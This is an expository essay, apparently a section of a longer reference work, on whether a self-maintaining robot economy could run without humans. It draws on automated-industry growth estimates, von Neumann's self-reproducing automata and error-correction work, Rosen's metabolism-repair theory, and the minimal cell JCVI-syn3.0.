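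Suppose each machine tool in the example also needs 50 hours a year from a skilled person for an adjustment that no robot can make. The 30.3 machine tools then need about 1,515 hours a year, which is less than one full-time job. The largest eigenvalue is still 0.4, and the number of robots is still finite. But if that person disappears and nobody else can do the job, the machine tools stop, and then the robots wear out for lack of parts.

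The part of Lee's argument that holds is that machines will depend on people, whatever r is, if even one essential input can come only from people. But Lee would have to name a particular job or part to show that such an input exists, since the general complexity of robots isn't evidence of one.

A stockpile can postpone the problem. If 1,000 robots each used one special chip every five years, 2,000 spare chips would last them ten years. A superintelligent machine could spend that time learning to make the chip, or redesigning the robots so they didn't need it.

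A low upkeep ratio makes redesign easier. Suppose the robots in the earlier example had to use cruder parts that tripled their upkeep ratio, from 0.15 to 0.45. The fleet would grow from 1,176 to about 1,818, which is inconvenient but manageable. Robots that began at r = 0.4 couldn't switch to such parts, because tripling their ratio would take it past 1. So an input that today's factories use is essential only if every substitute is unavailable or would push the whole system past that limit.

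### How fast robots could make more robots

A fleet can build extra robots only with the labour left over after repairs and replacements, so a fleet that can double in size can already maintain itself. Estimates of how fast an automated industry could grow are therefore relevant to Lee's argument, although people usually make them for other reasons, such as working out how quickly a country with advanced AI could overtake its rivals.

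Forethought expects industry to speed up in stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, watching and advising them through devices such as phones, much as in the society Lee imagined. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would do about twice as much, better management would triple output, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again.

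A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *The Industrial Explosion*, doubted the last of these factors. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, and many people who lost office jobs might prefer to live on benefits. Even if the tenfold figure is too high, AI would depend on people at least as much in this stage as it does now, because people would still do most of the physical work.

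In the next stage, autonomous factories replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar expect the whole collection of machines to copy itself, as in Zuse's workshop, but not any single robot. A later stage would shrink the machinery to the scale of molecules.

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that early autonomous factories, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour, could double in about one year.

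The first calculation compares what factories produce with what factories cost. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note has "billions", which must be a mistake for "trillions"). If all that output were new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that time by a factor of two to four. The calculation leaves out human labor, which now accounts for roughly half of production costs, but Davidson and Hadshar think that running the factories day and night would more than make up for its loss.

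The other method starts with the robot that pays for itself in five months. A growing fleet would take longer than that to double, because it would soon need new factories, and large factories now take one to two years to build. Those factories would also have to earn back their cost much sooner than the ten years over which it is normally spread. These corrections raise the doubling time to between one and two years, and savings on human office work then lower it to about one year.

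Davidson and Hadshar present this as a rough note, and the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years" where the main text has about one. The difference matters a lot for forecasting military power but much less for the regress argument, since a fleet that doubles in five years can also maintain itself.

### Binder's input-output estimate

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, did a more detailed version of the calculation with real input-output tables. The latest detailed American tables cover 2017 and about 400 industries. Binder replaced all human labour with robots and computing, and otherwise kept each industry's 2017 methods. He then asked how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

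In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the balance amounts to

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Ax is the materials and services that industries use up, as before. Dx is the output that replaces equipment and buildings that wear out each year. K is the stock of equipment and buildings each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so gKx is the new capacity needed to grow at rate g. Binder looks for the largest g that the equation allows, a method he takes from von Neumann.

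The calculation therefore already includes maintenance. According to the appendices to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and buildings 2–4%. If the largest eigenvalue of A + D were 1 or more, upkeep would absorb all output and g could not be positive.

With free labour, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.61 a year, which means doubling in 1.1 years. The doubling time lengthens as he adds more realistic costs:

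| Costs included, each row adding to the one above | Plants run as they are now | Plants staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots at $30,000 each, plus computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Dearer mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building and installation | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

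In the fastest-growing form of this economy, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. If Binder's cost estimates are even roughly right, most of the effort of sustaining a machine economy would go into things other than making robots.

He may be wrong about costs. He writes that making robots and computer chips ten times as expensive wouldn't significantly affect growth, but his own figures show the doubling time rising from 1.2 to 2.1 years at current plant use. The economy still grows, which is fairly reassuring about durability, because a tenfold price applies to every robot the economy builds, whereas wearing out ten times as fast raises only the number of replacements.

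Growth would also take time to reach these rates, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that energy output would take about four years to double after full automation, then about two more to double again. The number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

Binder thinks better methods could shorten the eventual doubling time to between four and eight months. One of them is to build less durable equipment. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that an economy that doubled every year would grow a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life. Such an economy would do better with cheaper equipment that wore out sooner. AI systems that only wanted to survive would have the opposite incentive, to build robots that lasted.

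The idea is older than either estimate. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that factories can already double physical capital within weeks or months, and that growth is slow because nobody can produce workers that fast. With good substitutes for almost all factory workers, he thought it plausible that the economy could double every month or so. Binder's tables suggest that monthly doubling is too fast for existing methods.

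### Objections to the estimates

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown such growth is possible, but thinks his work gives very little idea of how likely it is. This seems right, because Binder assumes that robots can do everything people do in industry, which Lee doubts. Binder acknowledges that economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen, but he considers that a claim about technology, not economics. The estimates are good evidence that fully capable robots would have an upkeep ratio below 1, but not that anyone will build such robots.

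Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone released from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. That is a reasonable answer to the worry that growth would stall early, but it doesn't show that a machine could do without people, since every factory would still stop if nobody did the remaining task.

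Other critics point to raw materials and energy. One LessWrong reader complained that *The Industrial Explosion* ignored Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts hold it back. Robot factories need ores and energy, and a surge in demand would sharply raise the price of both. Another reader argued that solar panels also limit growth, because a panel must first collect as much energy as it takes to make the next one.

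Binder tests some of this in *The AI Industrial Explosion* by assuming that mining, including oil and gas, needs ten times as much equipment for the same output. Growth falls from 0.79 to 0.32 a year, so the economy doubles in a little over two years instead of less than one. In the paper's fourth part, he calculates how long each industry would take to produce enough to replace its own equipment, including indirect inputs. Machine-tool makers would take about a month. Solar power would take about 1.6 years, the longest of any industry he lists, but still far less than the 25 years that solar installations typically last.

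Scarce metals could be a bigger problem. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that matching today's output of gold and silver by extracting them from common rock would cost more than the entire economy, and noted that gold is fairly important in electronics. Rising prices would encourage people, or machines, to use less gold. Binder makes a similar point about copper, which aluminium can replace in most electrical equipment, though the equipment would be somewhat larger.

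Advanced chips are probably the most serious difficulty. Another reader of the series expected them to be the main bottleneck, because chipmaking is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips account for too small a share of the necessary equipment to slow growth much, but he conceded that he might be missing a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry.

That concession matters more for Lee's argument than for Binder's. The tables measure everything in dollars and group millions of products into about 400 industries. A chemical that accounted for a millionth of a chip plant's spending would hardly affect any entry, even if the plant couldn't run without it and only a few people knew how to make it. Tacit knowledge is even harder to find, because it appears only as part of somebody's wages. Finding inputs like these would take something closer to the detailed map of the AI production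 stack that Cotra wants.

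## Whether a machine can build something as complex as itself

All these growth estimates assume that robots can build robots as good as themselves. If each generation came out slightly worse, the upkeep ratio would rise. A fleet that started at r = 0.15, with the ratio rising 10% per generation, would pass r = 1 after 20 generations and then run down. So if a maker had to be more complex than what it makes, Lee could still be right about robots.

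Von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks edited after his death, includes lectures from 1949 about two beliefs that seem obvious but contradict each other. One is that living things make others like themselves, and that simple organisms have evolved into much more complicated ones. The other is that a machine must be more complicated than what it makes, as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it produces. To build another machine, a machine seems to need a complete description of it and rules for carrying out the work, so it should have to contain everything in its product and more.

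### A blueprint of the blueprint

This doubt is old. When Descartes told Queen Christina of Sweden that animals were a kind of machine, she reportedly pointed to a clock and told him to make sure it had offspring. The computer scientists Moshe Sipper and James Reggia retell the story in their Scientific American article *Go Forth and Replicate*, then state the problem more precisely.

Suppose a machine tries to copy itself from a blueprint. The blueprint is part of the machine, so a complete blueprint would have to include a drawing of itself, which would have to include a smaller drawing, and so on. Sipper and Reggia compare this to an architect who tries to draw a perfect plan of her own studio, including the plan itself. If she leaves the plan out of the drawing, the builders will put up a studio with a blank space where the plan should be.

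If this regress were real, construction could never start, because all the nested drawings would have to exist first. Extra robots wouldn't help, since no machine can hold an endless series of drawings.

The solution is to put a photocopier in the studio. The plan shows the photocopier and everything else in the building except the plan itself. When the builders finish, they photocopy the plan and leave the copy in the new studio.

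A machine might also copy itself without a blueprint, by examining its own parts. Von Neumann considered a machine tool that would search over any object, list its parts and connections, and build a duplicate. He thought it would be easier to work from a description. The parts of a real machine connect in all directions, so it is hard to track which ones the tool has already listed. A description can be a single line of symbols, which is easy to copy. He pictured a chain of rigid rods, with a rod sticking out to the side for 1 and no rod for 0.

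### Von Neumann's solution

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts. In 1948 he described eight kinds of parts to a small group of friends. Four handled signals, and the others were a girder, a muscle that contracts, a part that welds and a part that cuts. The machine could identify any part that bumped into it with a simple test, since a girder doesn't pass on a signal and a muscle shortens when it receives one.

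Let D(X) be the description of a machine X. Von Neumann's design has three units:

- The constructor, A, follows D(X) and builds X from the loose parts. It uses up the description as it goes.
- The copier, B, turns one D(X) into two, without following the instructions in it.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on at the right times, then attaches a description to the new machine and releases it.

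None of these units can reproduce by itself. A can build any machine, but only from a description that is already as complex as the machine, and B can only copy what someone gives it. Von Neumann's decisive step was to give the three units a description of A + B + C, which is a description of themselves.

| Step | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | (A + B + C) + D(A + B + C) |
| B copies the description | (A + B + C) + D(A + B + C) + D(A + B + C) |
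| A follows one copy and uses it up | (A + B + C) + (A + B + C) + D(A + B + C) |
| C attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it | (A + B + C) and, separately, (A + B + C) + D(A + B + C) |

The new machine is identical to the old one as it was at the start, including its description. The old machine has lost its description, but Burks pointed out that it would still have one if B made three copies instead of two.

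The machine needs no further blueprint, because D(A + B + C) describes only the three units. B copies the description for the new machine, and it copies any chain of rods the same way, whatever the chain means. The machine therefore uses the description both as data to copy and as instructions to follow.

Von Neumann argued that the design is not circular, even though C has to handle an X that contains C, because he had defined all three units to work with any X before choosing a particular one. Similarly, an engineer can design a photocopier without knowing that someone will use it to copy its own manual.

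The design can also make something more complex than itself. Let F be any other machine, such as a lathe. If A + B + C holds the description D(A + B + C + F), it will build A + B + C + F and attach a copy of that description. The offspring then has a lathe that its parent lacked, and can pass it on to its own offspring.

The extra complexity requires a longer description, which has to come from somewhere. In evolution, it comes from random changes. Von Neumann noted that a random change to the part describing A, B or C would leave the next generation sterile, while a change to the part describing F would give the offspring a different F that they could hand down. A superintelligent machine wouldn't have to wait for useful random changes, because it should be good at writing better descriptions itself.

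So a maker doesn't always have to be more complex than its product. Lee may be right that maintenance robots would be fantastically complex, but that doesn't mean only something more complex could build them.

### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann agreed that machine tools make things simpler than themselves. He concluded that there is a minimum number of parts below which this is true of any machine. Above it, a properly arranged machine can make its equal or something better, and the process "can become explosive". A lathe is below the threshold because it can shape metal but can't read a description of a lathe, collect the parts and put them together.

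The minimum number of parts a machine needs to build something as complex as itself depends on what counts as a part. Von Neumann guessed that it was in the millions for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, though he admitted he had no good estimate.

Much smaller machines can copy themselves if they don't have to build anything else. Freitas and Merkle quote a critic who calls the ability to build any machine "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only needs to copy itself. In 1984 Christopher Langton designed a self-copying loop that filled just 86 squares of a simulated grid. Instructions travel around the loop until they reach an arm, where the grid's rules duplicate them. One copy stays in the loop and the other goes down the arm, causing it to build a new loop.

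Reggia and his colleague Jason Lohn later achieved self-copying without a description. They used simulated evolution to search for rules under which a block of four components would copy itself. The search usually took about 150 generations.

In these smaller examples, though, replication depends more on the rules of the simulated world. In an extreme case that Sipper and Reggia describe, a square becomes a plus sign whenever exactly one of its four neighbours is a plus sign. A single plus sign then multiplies across the grid, although it is hardly a machine. Von Neumann similarly warned that if the parts are as capable as whole organisms, there is nothing left to explain.

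A robot that bolts together finished motors, sensors and computers could make a copy of itself, but most of the copy's complexity would be in components that the robot couldn't make.

### The parallel with DNA

Von Neumann's *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture from 1948, contains the scheme five years before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, and the copier's work to the duplication of genetic material when cells multiply. Cells do use DNA in both ways, copying it when they divide and reading it to make proteins.

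The description was easy to confuse with the machinery that follows it. In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger described chromosomes as both the architect's plan and the builder's craft. In a passage reproduced in Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, the biologist Sydney Brenner said this was wrong, because the genetic code only describes the machinery and can't do its work.

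McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp call von Neumann's designs "strikingly prescient" in *Who Needs Genomes?*, but Taylor and Dorin (2020) write in *Rise of the Self-Replicators* that the designs had little effect on genetics. Von Neumann also saw a limit to the comparison with genes, since he suspected that a gene holds only general cues, whereas his machine needs a complete description.

### What the model leaves out

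The floating machine was hard to analyse in detail, because its parts had to move, collide and line up. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a simpler setting, now known as a cellular automaton. It is a grid of squares, or cells, each in one of a fixed number of states. At each time step, all the cells update by the same rule, which depends only on a cell's own state and those of its neighbours. In von Neumann's version, each cell has 29 possible states and four neighbours.

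A "machine" in this world is a pattern of states, and building one means changing the states of blank cells. It needs almost none of what this reference calls maintenance, because blank cells never run out and don't have to be mined or refined, the machine uses no fuel, and cells never wear out.

Von Neumann acknowledged that his list of ready-made parts left out half the problem, and that "it may be the more important half". He meant the question of how to make such parts from real matter. He also set energy aside, planning to return to it later, perhaps by adding a battery to the list. Burks counts five models that he considered, including one with continuous equations in place of separate cells and one that would allow for chance. Von Neumann worked out only the grid version in detail, and Burks had to finish it because von Neumann stopped work on the manuscript in 1953 and died in 1957.

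We therefore can't tell from the design whether a robot could machine a gearbox to the same accuracy as the one in its own arm, or how many hours the new gearbox would last, and the upkeep ratio depends on both.

### Running the design on a computer

Computers in von Neumann's lifetime couldn't simulate his self-reproducing machine. Taylor and Dorin give an early estimate of about 200,000 cells for one machine with its description, and a simulation needs room for at least two. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation in 1995, using 32 states per cell instead of von Neumann's 29. Its working parts took up 6,329 cells and its description 145,315. Making one copy took 63 billion updates, or about two years at a thousand updates a second, so they hadn't yet seen it reproduce when they published the design.

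In 2008 William Buckley published versions that work with the original 29 states. Faster software can now run a complete reproduction on a desktop computer in minutes. So Sipper and Reggia's remark that nobody had simulated the whole machine is out of date.

These machines have far fewer parts than the millions von Neumann guessed, although a cell in a grid isn't really comparable to a girder or a muscle. In the 1995 version, the description is 23 times as large as the machinery that reads it. If real replicators were similar, most of what they had to reproduce would be information, which is much easier to copy than hardware.

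All of these machines are fragile. Taylor and Dorin point out that von Neumann's design has no system for maintaining itself and that almost any outside damage would threaten it. A single wrong cell can block a signal or send the construction arm to the wrong place.

Reproduction can make up for some fragility, because a machine that copies itself before it fails doesn't need to last. Suppose that 90% of copies work. If each machine makes two copies in its lifetime, it leaves an average of 1.8 working successors, and the population grows. If each makes only one, it leaves an average of 0.9, and after ten generations the population is about 35% of its original size. Von Neumann's scheme makes an average above one possible in principle, but real machines have to be reliable enough to achieve it.

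### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Von Neumann worked on reliability separately. In the discussion after his 1948 lecture, he described a regress very like Lee's. One can always build a second machine to watch the first and correct its errors, he said, but then nobody checks the second. Adding a third or fourth machine "merely shifts the problem" and may make it worse, because more machines have more components that can fail.

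His answer was to have machines check one another. Suppose a machine makes one error in every ten billion operations and has to solve a problem that takes a trillion. It will make about 100 errors, so its result will be useless. Now let three such machines work on the problem together and compare results after every operation. If one disagrees with the other two, it adopts their answer. The group goes wrong only if two machines err on the same operation, and the chance of that happening anywhere in the problem is

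10¹² × 3 × 10⁻²⁰ = 3 × 10⁻⁸

or about one in 33 million. Three imperfect machines do the job, and no fourth machine has to supervise them.

This calculation assumes that the machines err independently and that the comparison never goes wrong. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, explains that the components that compare the votes would also be unreliable, so one would need votes on the votes, and the regress would start again.

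The first method in von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) combined three unreliable networks and some comparing devices, also unreliable, into a larger, more reliable network. The method could not reduce errors below a certain level, and the number of components grew exponentially with the size of the original machine.

His second method, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of wires. The bundle counts as a 1 if nearly all its wires carry a 1, and as a 0 if very few do. Groups of components process whole bundles, and when the wires in a bundle start to differ, further groups push them back towards the same value. Every component can fail, including those that do the correcting, but a few failures don't change the bundle's value, so the chain of components correcting other components can end without one that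 never fails.

The method required many extra components. In Shannon's example, a component fails once in 200 operations, and using 60,000 components in place of each one cuts the error rate to one in 10²⁰. At that rate, a machine as large and fast as a brain could run for a hundred years with about one error.

Later theory made this look less extravagant. Roy and Beiu report in *MAJ-3 MUX* that for circuits made of threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on, the number of spare components per original component need only grow with the logarithm of the circuit's size. Doubling a circuit adds only a fixed amount to that number. Engineers have also returned to multiplexing for very small electronic devices, which PRISM's *NAND Multiplexing* describes as prone to manufacturing defects, ageing and temporary faults.

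The errors discussed so far are errors in information, which a machine can correct by overwriting them. Even this takes continual work, because stored information decays and needs active maintenance, as Gács (1986) notes. The description in a self-reproducing machine needs the same maintenance, though keeping several copies and comparing them would take fairly few resources.

Broken hardware is harder to deal with, because a majority vote can't repair a worn bearing. Suppose each of three machines has a 1% chance of breaking permanently in any week, and the group works as long as two of them do. If nobody replaces broken machines, the group has about a 36% chance of failing within a year, only slightly better than the 41% for a single machine. If somebody replaces them every week, the chance falls to about 1.5%. Most of the benefit of redundancy comes from these replacements, so the group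 can't go long without a factory to supply them.

Von Neumann calculated that if a single misfiring neuron were fatal, a person could live 60 years only if neurons misfired no more than once in 2 × 10²⁰ firings. He doubted that neurons were nearly that reliable. He argued that an organism ignores errors that don't matter, works around those that do and repairs what it can later. It fails only when too much irreparable damage has built up. Computers of his day stopped at the first error so that an engineer could find it. Software that moves a training job off a faulty server is closer to the organism's approach, but a technician still repairs the server.

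The biologist Paul Weiss objected that nobody could foresee everything that might go wrong and build in a remedy for each case. Von Neumann replied that a designer needs to foresee only the general kind of damage. Armour plate that withstands impacts up to a certain strength will do so even against a new kind of gun. This is a fair answer for damage within known limits, but it is less convincing for kinds of damage the designer didn't consider.

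Warren McCulloch, a pioneer in the mathematics of nerve networks, then asked about computers that could replace their own parts after an air raid. Von Neumann had no doubt that people could design machines to repair themselves under suitable conditions, and he called the remaining questions quantitative. He thought the practical obstacle was materials, because injured tissue tends to restore itself and metal mostly doesn't, even though metal may seem more stable. He regarded this as a shortcoming of 1948 technology, which would presumably improve.

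## How the cell avoids the regress

Living tissue can restore itself largely because cells keep replacing their own parts. Cells face the same problem as Lee's robots. A bacterium runs on hundreds or thousands of kinds of molecular machine, and all of them eventually fail, including the ones that replace the others. Nothing outside the cell repairs them. According to *From L'Homme Machine to metabolic closure*, an organism relies on nothing from its surroundings except food.

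### How a bacterium rebuilds itself

Most of a cell's machines are proteins, which are chains of amino acids folded into particular shapes. Many proteins are enzymes, which speed up a chemical reaction and come out of it unchanged. To make a protein, the cell copies a gene from its DNA into RNA. A ribosome then reads the RNA and joins amino acids in the order it specifies.

A ribosome consists of RNA and, in bacteria, more than 50 proteins, which older ribosomes make the same way they make any other protein. In the fast-growing bacterium *E. coli*, a ribosome joins about 20 amino acids a second, and its own proteins contain about 7,500 in total, so one ribosome could make the proteins for another in about six minutes. To do this, it needs enzymes to supply the amino acids, the energy and the RNA copies of genes, and ribosomes make those enzymes too.

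*E. coli* has about 4,200 genes for proteins and can divide every 20 minutes when food is plentiful. Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly the bacterium replaces about 3,200 of these proteins in *Global protein turnover quantification in Escherichia coli reveals cytoplasmic recycling*. They fed the bacteria ordinary nitrogen and then switched to a heavier form. Proteins made after the switch were heavier, so the proportion of heavy to light copies showed how fast the cell replaced each protein.

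Bacteria that were short of carbon and doubled every six hours actively broke down only about 15% of their kinds of protein. The rest lasted a long time, but the cells didn't need to break them down because growth diluted them. After a day, or four doublings, only a sixteenth of a typical cell's stock of a stable protein would be more than a day old.

When nitrogen ran short, the share of proteins that the cells broke down rose to 43%. Proteins hold about two-thirds of a cell's nitrogen, so breaking them down probably gave the cells amino acids for new proteins. An old part of a cell can supply the material for its replacement, which is usually harder with a machine part such as a gearbox.

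The enzymes that repair DNA also need replacing. DNA has two matching strands, so if something damages one, enzymes can cut out the damaged stretch and rebuild it from the other. Another enzyme, DnaQ, corrects mistakes in newly copied DNA. Gupta and colleagues found that half the cell's DnaQ disappears every 1.2 hours, so only about 3% of the original remains after six hours. Ribosomes make replacement DnaQ from a gene that DnaQ itself helps keep accurate.

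The cell also destroys the machinery that breaks down its old proteins. A protein called ClpA unfolds other proteins so that its partner, ClpP, can cut them up, and the pair also destroys ClpA. If you ask what maintains each part of the cell, and then what maintains that, you soon come back to a part you have already named.

Cells can't repair everything, so some die, and others divide to replace them. Each division turns one cell into two, so a population of bacteria can keep growing as long as more than half its cells survive to divide.

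### Robert Rosen's version of the regress

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen set out this problem mathematically in 1958 in his theory of metabolism-repair systems, or (M,R)-systems. His work is notoriously obscure. Letelier, Soto-Andrade and colleagues try to clarify it in *Organizational invariance and metabolic closure* (2006), and describe the problem as an endless chain of "repairers of repairers of repairers".

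Metabolism is the network of reactions that turns food into everything else the cell needs. Each reaction has a catalyst, usually an enzyme, and each catalyst eventually breaks down. Rosen therefore gave every catalyst a repair system that makes more of it. (Letelier and colleagues prefer "replacement", since the cell makes a new enzyme instead of fixing the old one.) But the repair systems also break down, and giving each its own repair system only repeats the problem.

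Someone outside a man-made machine can replace its worn parts, but an organism has to replace its own. Rosen therefore looked for a network that renews its own repair systems.

A small example from Letelier and colleagues shows how a loop can do this. The system takes in three ingredients, s, t and u, and joins them into larger molecules. Each of the larger molecules is also the catalyst for one of the reactions:

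| Reaction | Catalyst |
|---|---|
| s + t → st | stu |
| s + u → su | st |
| st + u → stu | su |

The catalyst stu helps make st, st helps make su, and su helps make stu. All three can break down, but the system never needs a fourth catalyst.

If any one of the three ran out, the other two could remake it. But if only su were left, the system couldn't recover, because it would need st to make stu and stu to make st.

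Real networks can have similar weak points. Rosen argued in his early papers that every (M,R)-system has at least one catalyst whose destruction would destroy the whole network. *Interactomes, manufacturomes and relational biology*, which compares cells with manufacturing systems, describes a network with one unit that nothing else can rebuild. It adds that a repair unit helps only if the system made enough of it before the failure.

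A growing cell would need to keep making even a catalyst that never broke. *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System*, which describes a similar set of reactions, notes that growth would otherwise dilute the catalyst. A growing robot fleet would have the same problem, since a lathe that lasted forever still couldn't serve twice as many robots.

Rosen's general solution uses three equations, which Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, set out step by step. Let A be the cell's food, f its metabolism and B everything its metabolism produces:

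B = f(A)

f = Φ(B)

Φ = β(f)

In the first equation, metabolism turns food into products. In the second, a replacement process, Φ, uses those products to renew metabolism. Φ also needs renewing, and β does this in the third equation. Something would then have to renew β, and so on without end.

Rosen stopped the chain by giving β's job to B, which the cell already makes. The third equation becomes

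Φ = B(f)

and everything that does any making is now a product of the system. He called such a system "closed to efficient causation". In Aristotle's terms, an efficient cause is whatever does the making, as a builder makes a house. The cell still takes in food and energy, but it makes all its own builders.

Rosen argued, roughly as follows, that a collection of products can act as a function. Each possible replacement process turns a given set of products into some metabolism. If no two processes turn them into the same metabolism, the metabolism identifies the process. The products therefore act as a rule that takes the metabolism, f, and gives back the replacement process, Φ.

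This condition is hard to meet. In the example with s, t and u, there are 27 ways to choose catalysts from the three products. Letelier and colleagues rule out 24 of them, mostly because a molecule would catalyse its own production, but the reactions don't determine which of the other three is right. The example therefore doesn't meet Rosen's condition, even though it can keep itself going. They did find an example in arithmetic that meets it. They also showed that the condition can hold only if far fewer metabolisms are possible than Rosen assumed.

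Rosen proved at most that his loop was logically possible. He never gave a concrete example, and he admitted that a physical version would be hard to build.

Self-maintaining machines probably don't need to pass Rosen's test. He thought the information about what to replace had to lie in the network's connections. But a robot fleet could keep its parts list in a file, much as von Neumann's machine carries a description of itself, and consult it when something breaks.

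### The dispute over machines

Rosen went further in *Life Itself* (1991), arguing that no computer model could fully capture a system closed in this way, and that organisms are therefore not machines. *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues, 2010) explains that few people dispute that organisms make their own catalysts. The disagreement is about what Rosen concluded from this.

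Landauer and Bellman (2002), in *Theoretical Biology*, called Rosen's mathematics incorrect and some of his claims false. Letelier and colleagues rejected this criticism because their arithmetical example has the properties that Landauer and Bellman had said were impossible. Chu and Ho's *A Category Theoretical Argument* (2006) also concluded that Rosen's central proof was wrong. Aloisius Louie, Rosen's former student, called Chu and Ho's argument "null and void". In their reply, *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines* (2007), Chu and Ho defended the argument but conceded that it was not a formal proof.

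Mossio and colleagues tried to settle the matter by writing Rosen's loop in the lambda calculus, a mathematical language that can express anything a computer can compute. Rosen's equations require the same expression to be a function, the input to a function and its result, which the lambda calculus allows. They concluded that a computer could simulate the loop, but agreed with Rosen that a simulation doesn't make the computer itself closed, because no program builds the hardware it runs on.

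In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) object that this version allows computations that never finish. If every computation must finish, they argue, Rosen's loop runs into the halting problem, which is that no single method can determine for every program whether it will stop. They also think that Mossio and colleagues changed Rosen's equations, though they call their conclusions provisional.

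The halting argument looks weak as an objection to self-maintaining machines. An engineer needs only good evidence that one design works, not a method that works for every possible design. A self-maintaining system is also meant to keep running rather than finish.

Computer models of cells have become quite detailed. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated the entire life cycle of a very simple bacterium, from the copying of its DNA to its division. The model doesn't follow every atom, but the University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) reports that the length of its cell cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one. Rubin and colleagues accept that computers can simulate many aspects of life, so this doesn't refute them.

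It hardly matters for Lee's argument who is right, because the argument concerns physical robots that build robots, not computer simulations of them. Louie himself insisted that Rosen never called artificial life impossible, only that he called life noncomputable. Chu and Ho likewise thought that Rosen's result, if correct, would apply to life inside a computer but probably not to artificial life built from chemicals, so it would be strange if it ruled out a self-maintaining machine built from metal.

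Rubin and colleagues make a stronger case about present AI. They acknowledge that language models now have memory, use tools and adjust to feedback, but none of this produces the chips or electricity that the models run on. This fairly describes how AI depends on people today, though it is little evidence of what robots might do later.

Letelier and colleagues point out that a sophisticated machine may alert its operator to some worn parts, but no machine monitors all its parts and replaces them itself when they wear out. They think designing one that did would be vastly harder than most people who write about life acknowledge.

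### How simple is the simplest cell?

Lee called the cell "relatively simple". The best test of that claim is JCVI-syn3.0, a cell that the J. Craig Venter Institute created in 2016 by removing as many genes as it could from the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides*. Researchers started from a synthetic version with 901 genes, inserted DNA at random to disrupt genes, and checked which disruptions the cells survived. They ended with 473 genes, 438 for proteins and 35 for RNA.

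This is still the smallest set of genes known to support a bacterium growing outside other cells. The genome has about half a million DNA letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries two bits. The genome would therefore fit in about 125 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph.

The genome is much harder to understand than to store. According to *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026), the functions of about 65 of the protein genes were unknown in 2016, and researchers could describe another 84 only in general terms. Together, these were almost a third of all the genes. Ten years later, the function of about 15% was still unknown. Mushegian and colleagues used predicted protein shapes to suggest functions for about a quarter of these, including several related to bacterial immune systems.

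Some of the genes whose functions researchers have identified since 2016 probably do maintenance. They seem to remove damaged proteins and RNA, or deal with toxic molecules that metabolic errors produce. Researchers at first overlooked these jobs, although the cell grows badly or dies without them. People listing everything that keeps a chip plant running could easily overlook essential jobs too.

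The cell also contains many parts. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a model of JCVI-syn3A, the bacterium that Thornburg and colleagues simulated and a slightly larger relative of syn3.0. The model has half the real cell's diameter and contains 7,193 protein molecules. A full-sized cell has eight times the volume, so it should have about 58,000.

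To divide, the cell must make about that many again. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* gives a typical timetable, based on 50 simulations. The cell starts copying its DNA after 5 minutes and finishes at 50, its volume has doubled by 65 minutes, and it divides at 105. That requires about nine new proteins a second, not counting replacements for any that break.

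Whether the cell is simple depends on the measure. It has far fewer kinds of part than a car factory, and its genome is tiny compared with the software in a modern robot. But some parts of even the simplest cell still have no known function, whereas engineers know what every part of a robot is for.

The minimal cell also owes much of its simplicity to outside help. *Exploring lipid diversity and minimalism to define membrane requirements for synthetic cells* explains that mycoplasmas can't make many of the molecules they need and must absorb them from their surroundings. Even in a rich laboratory broth, JCVI-syn3.0, the simplest known self-replicating cell, takes about three hours to double, compared with one hour for its natural ancestor. People prepare that broth, and the cell would soon die without them.

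People didn't build all of it, either. Researchers assembled the genome from short pieces of synthetic DNA, then put it into a living cell of a related species. The first ribosomes to read the new genome came from that cell.

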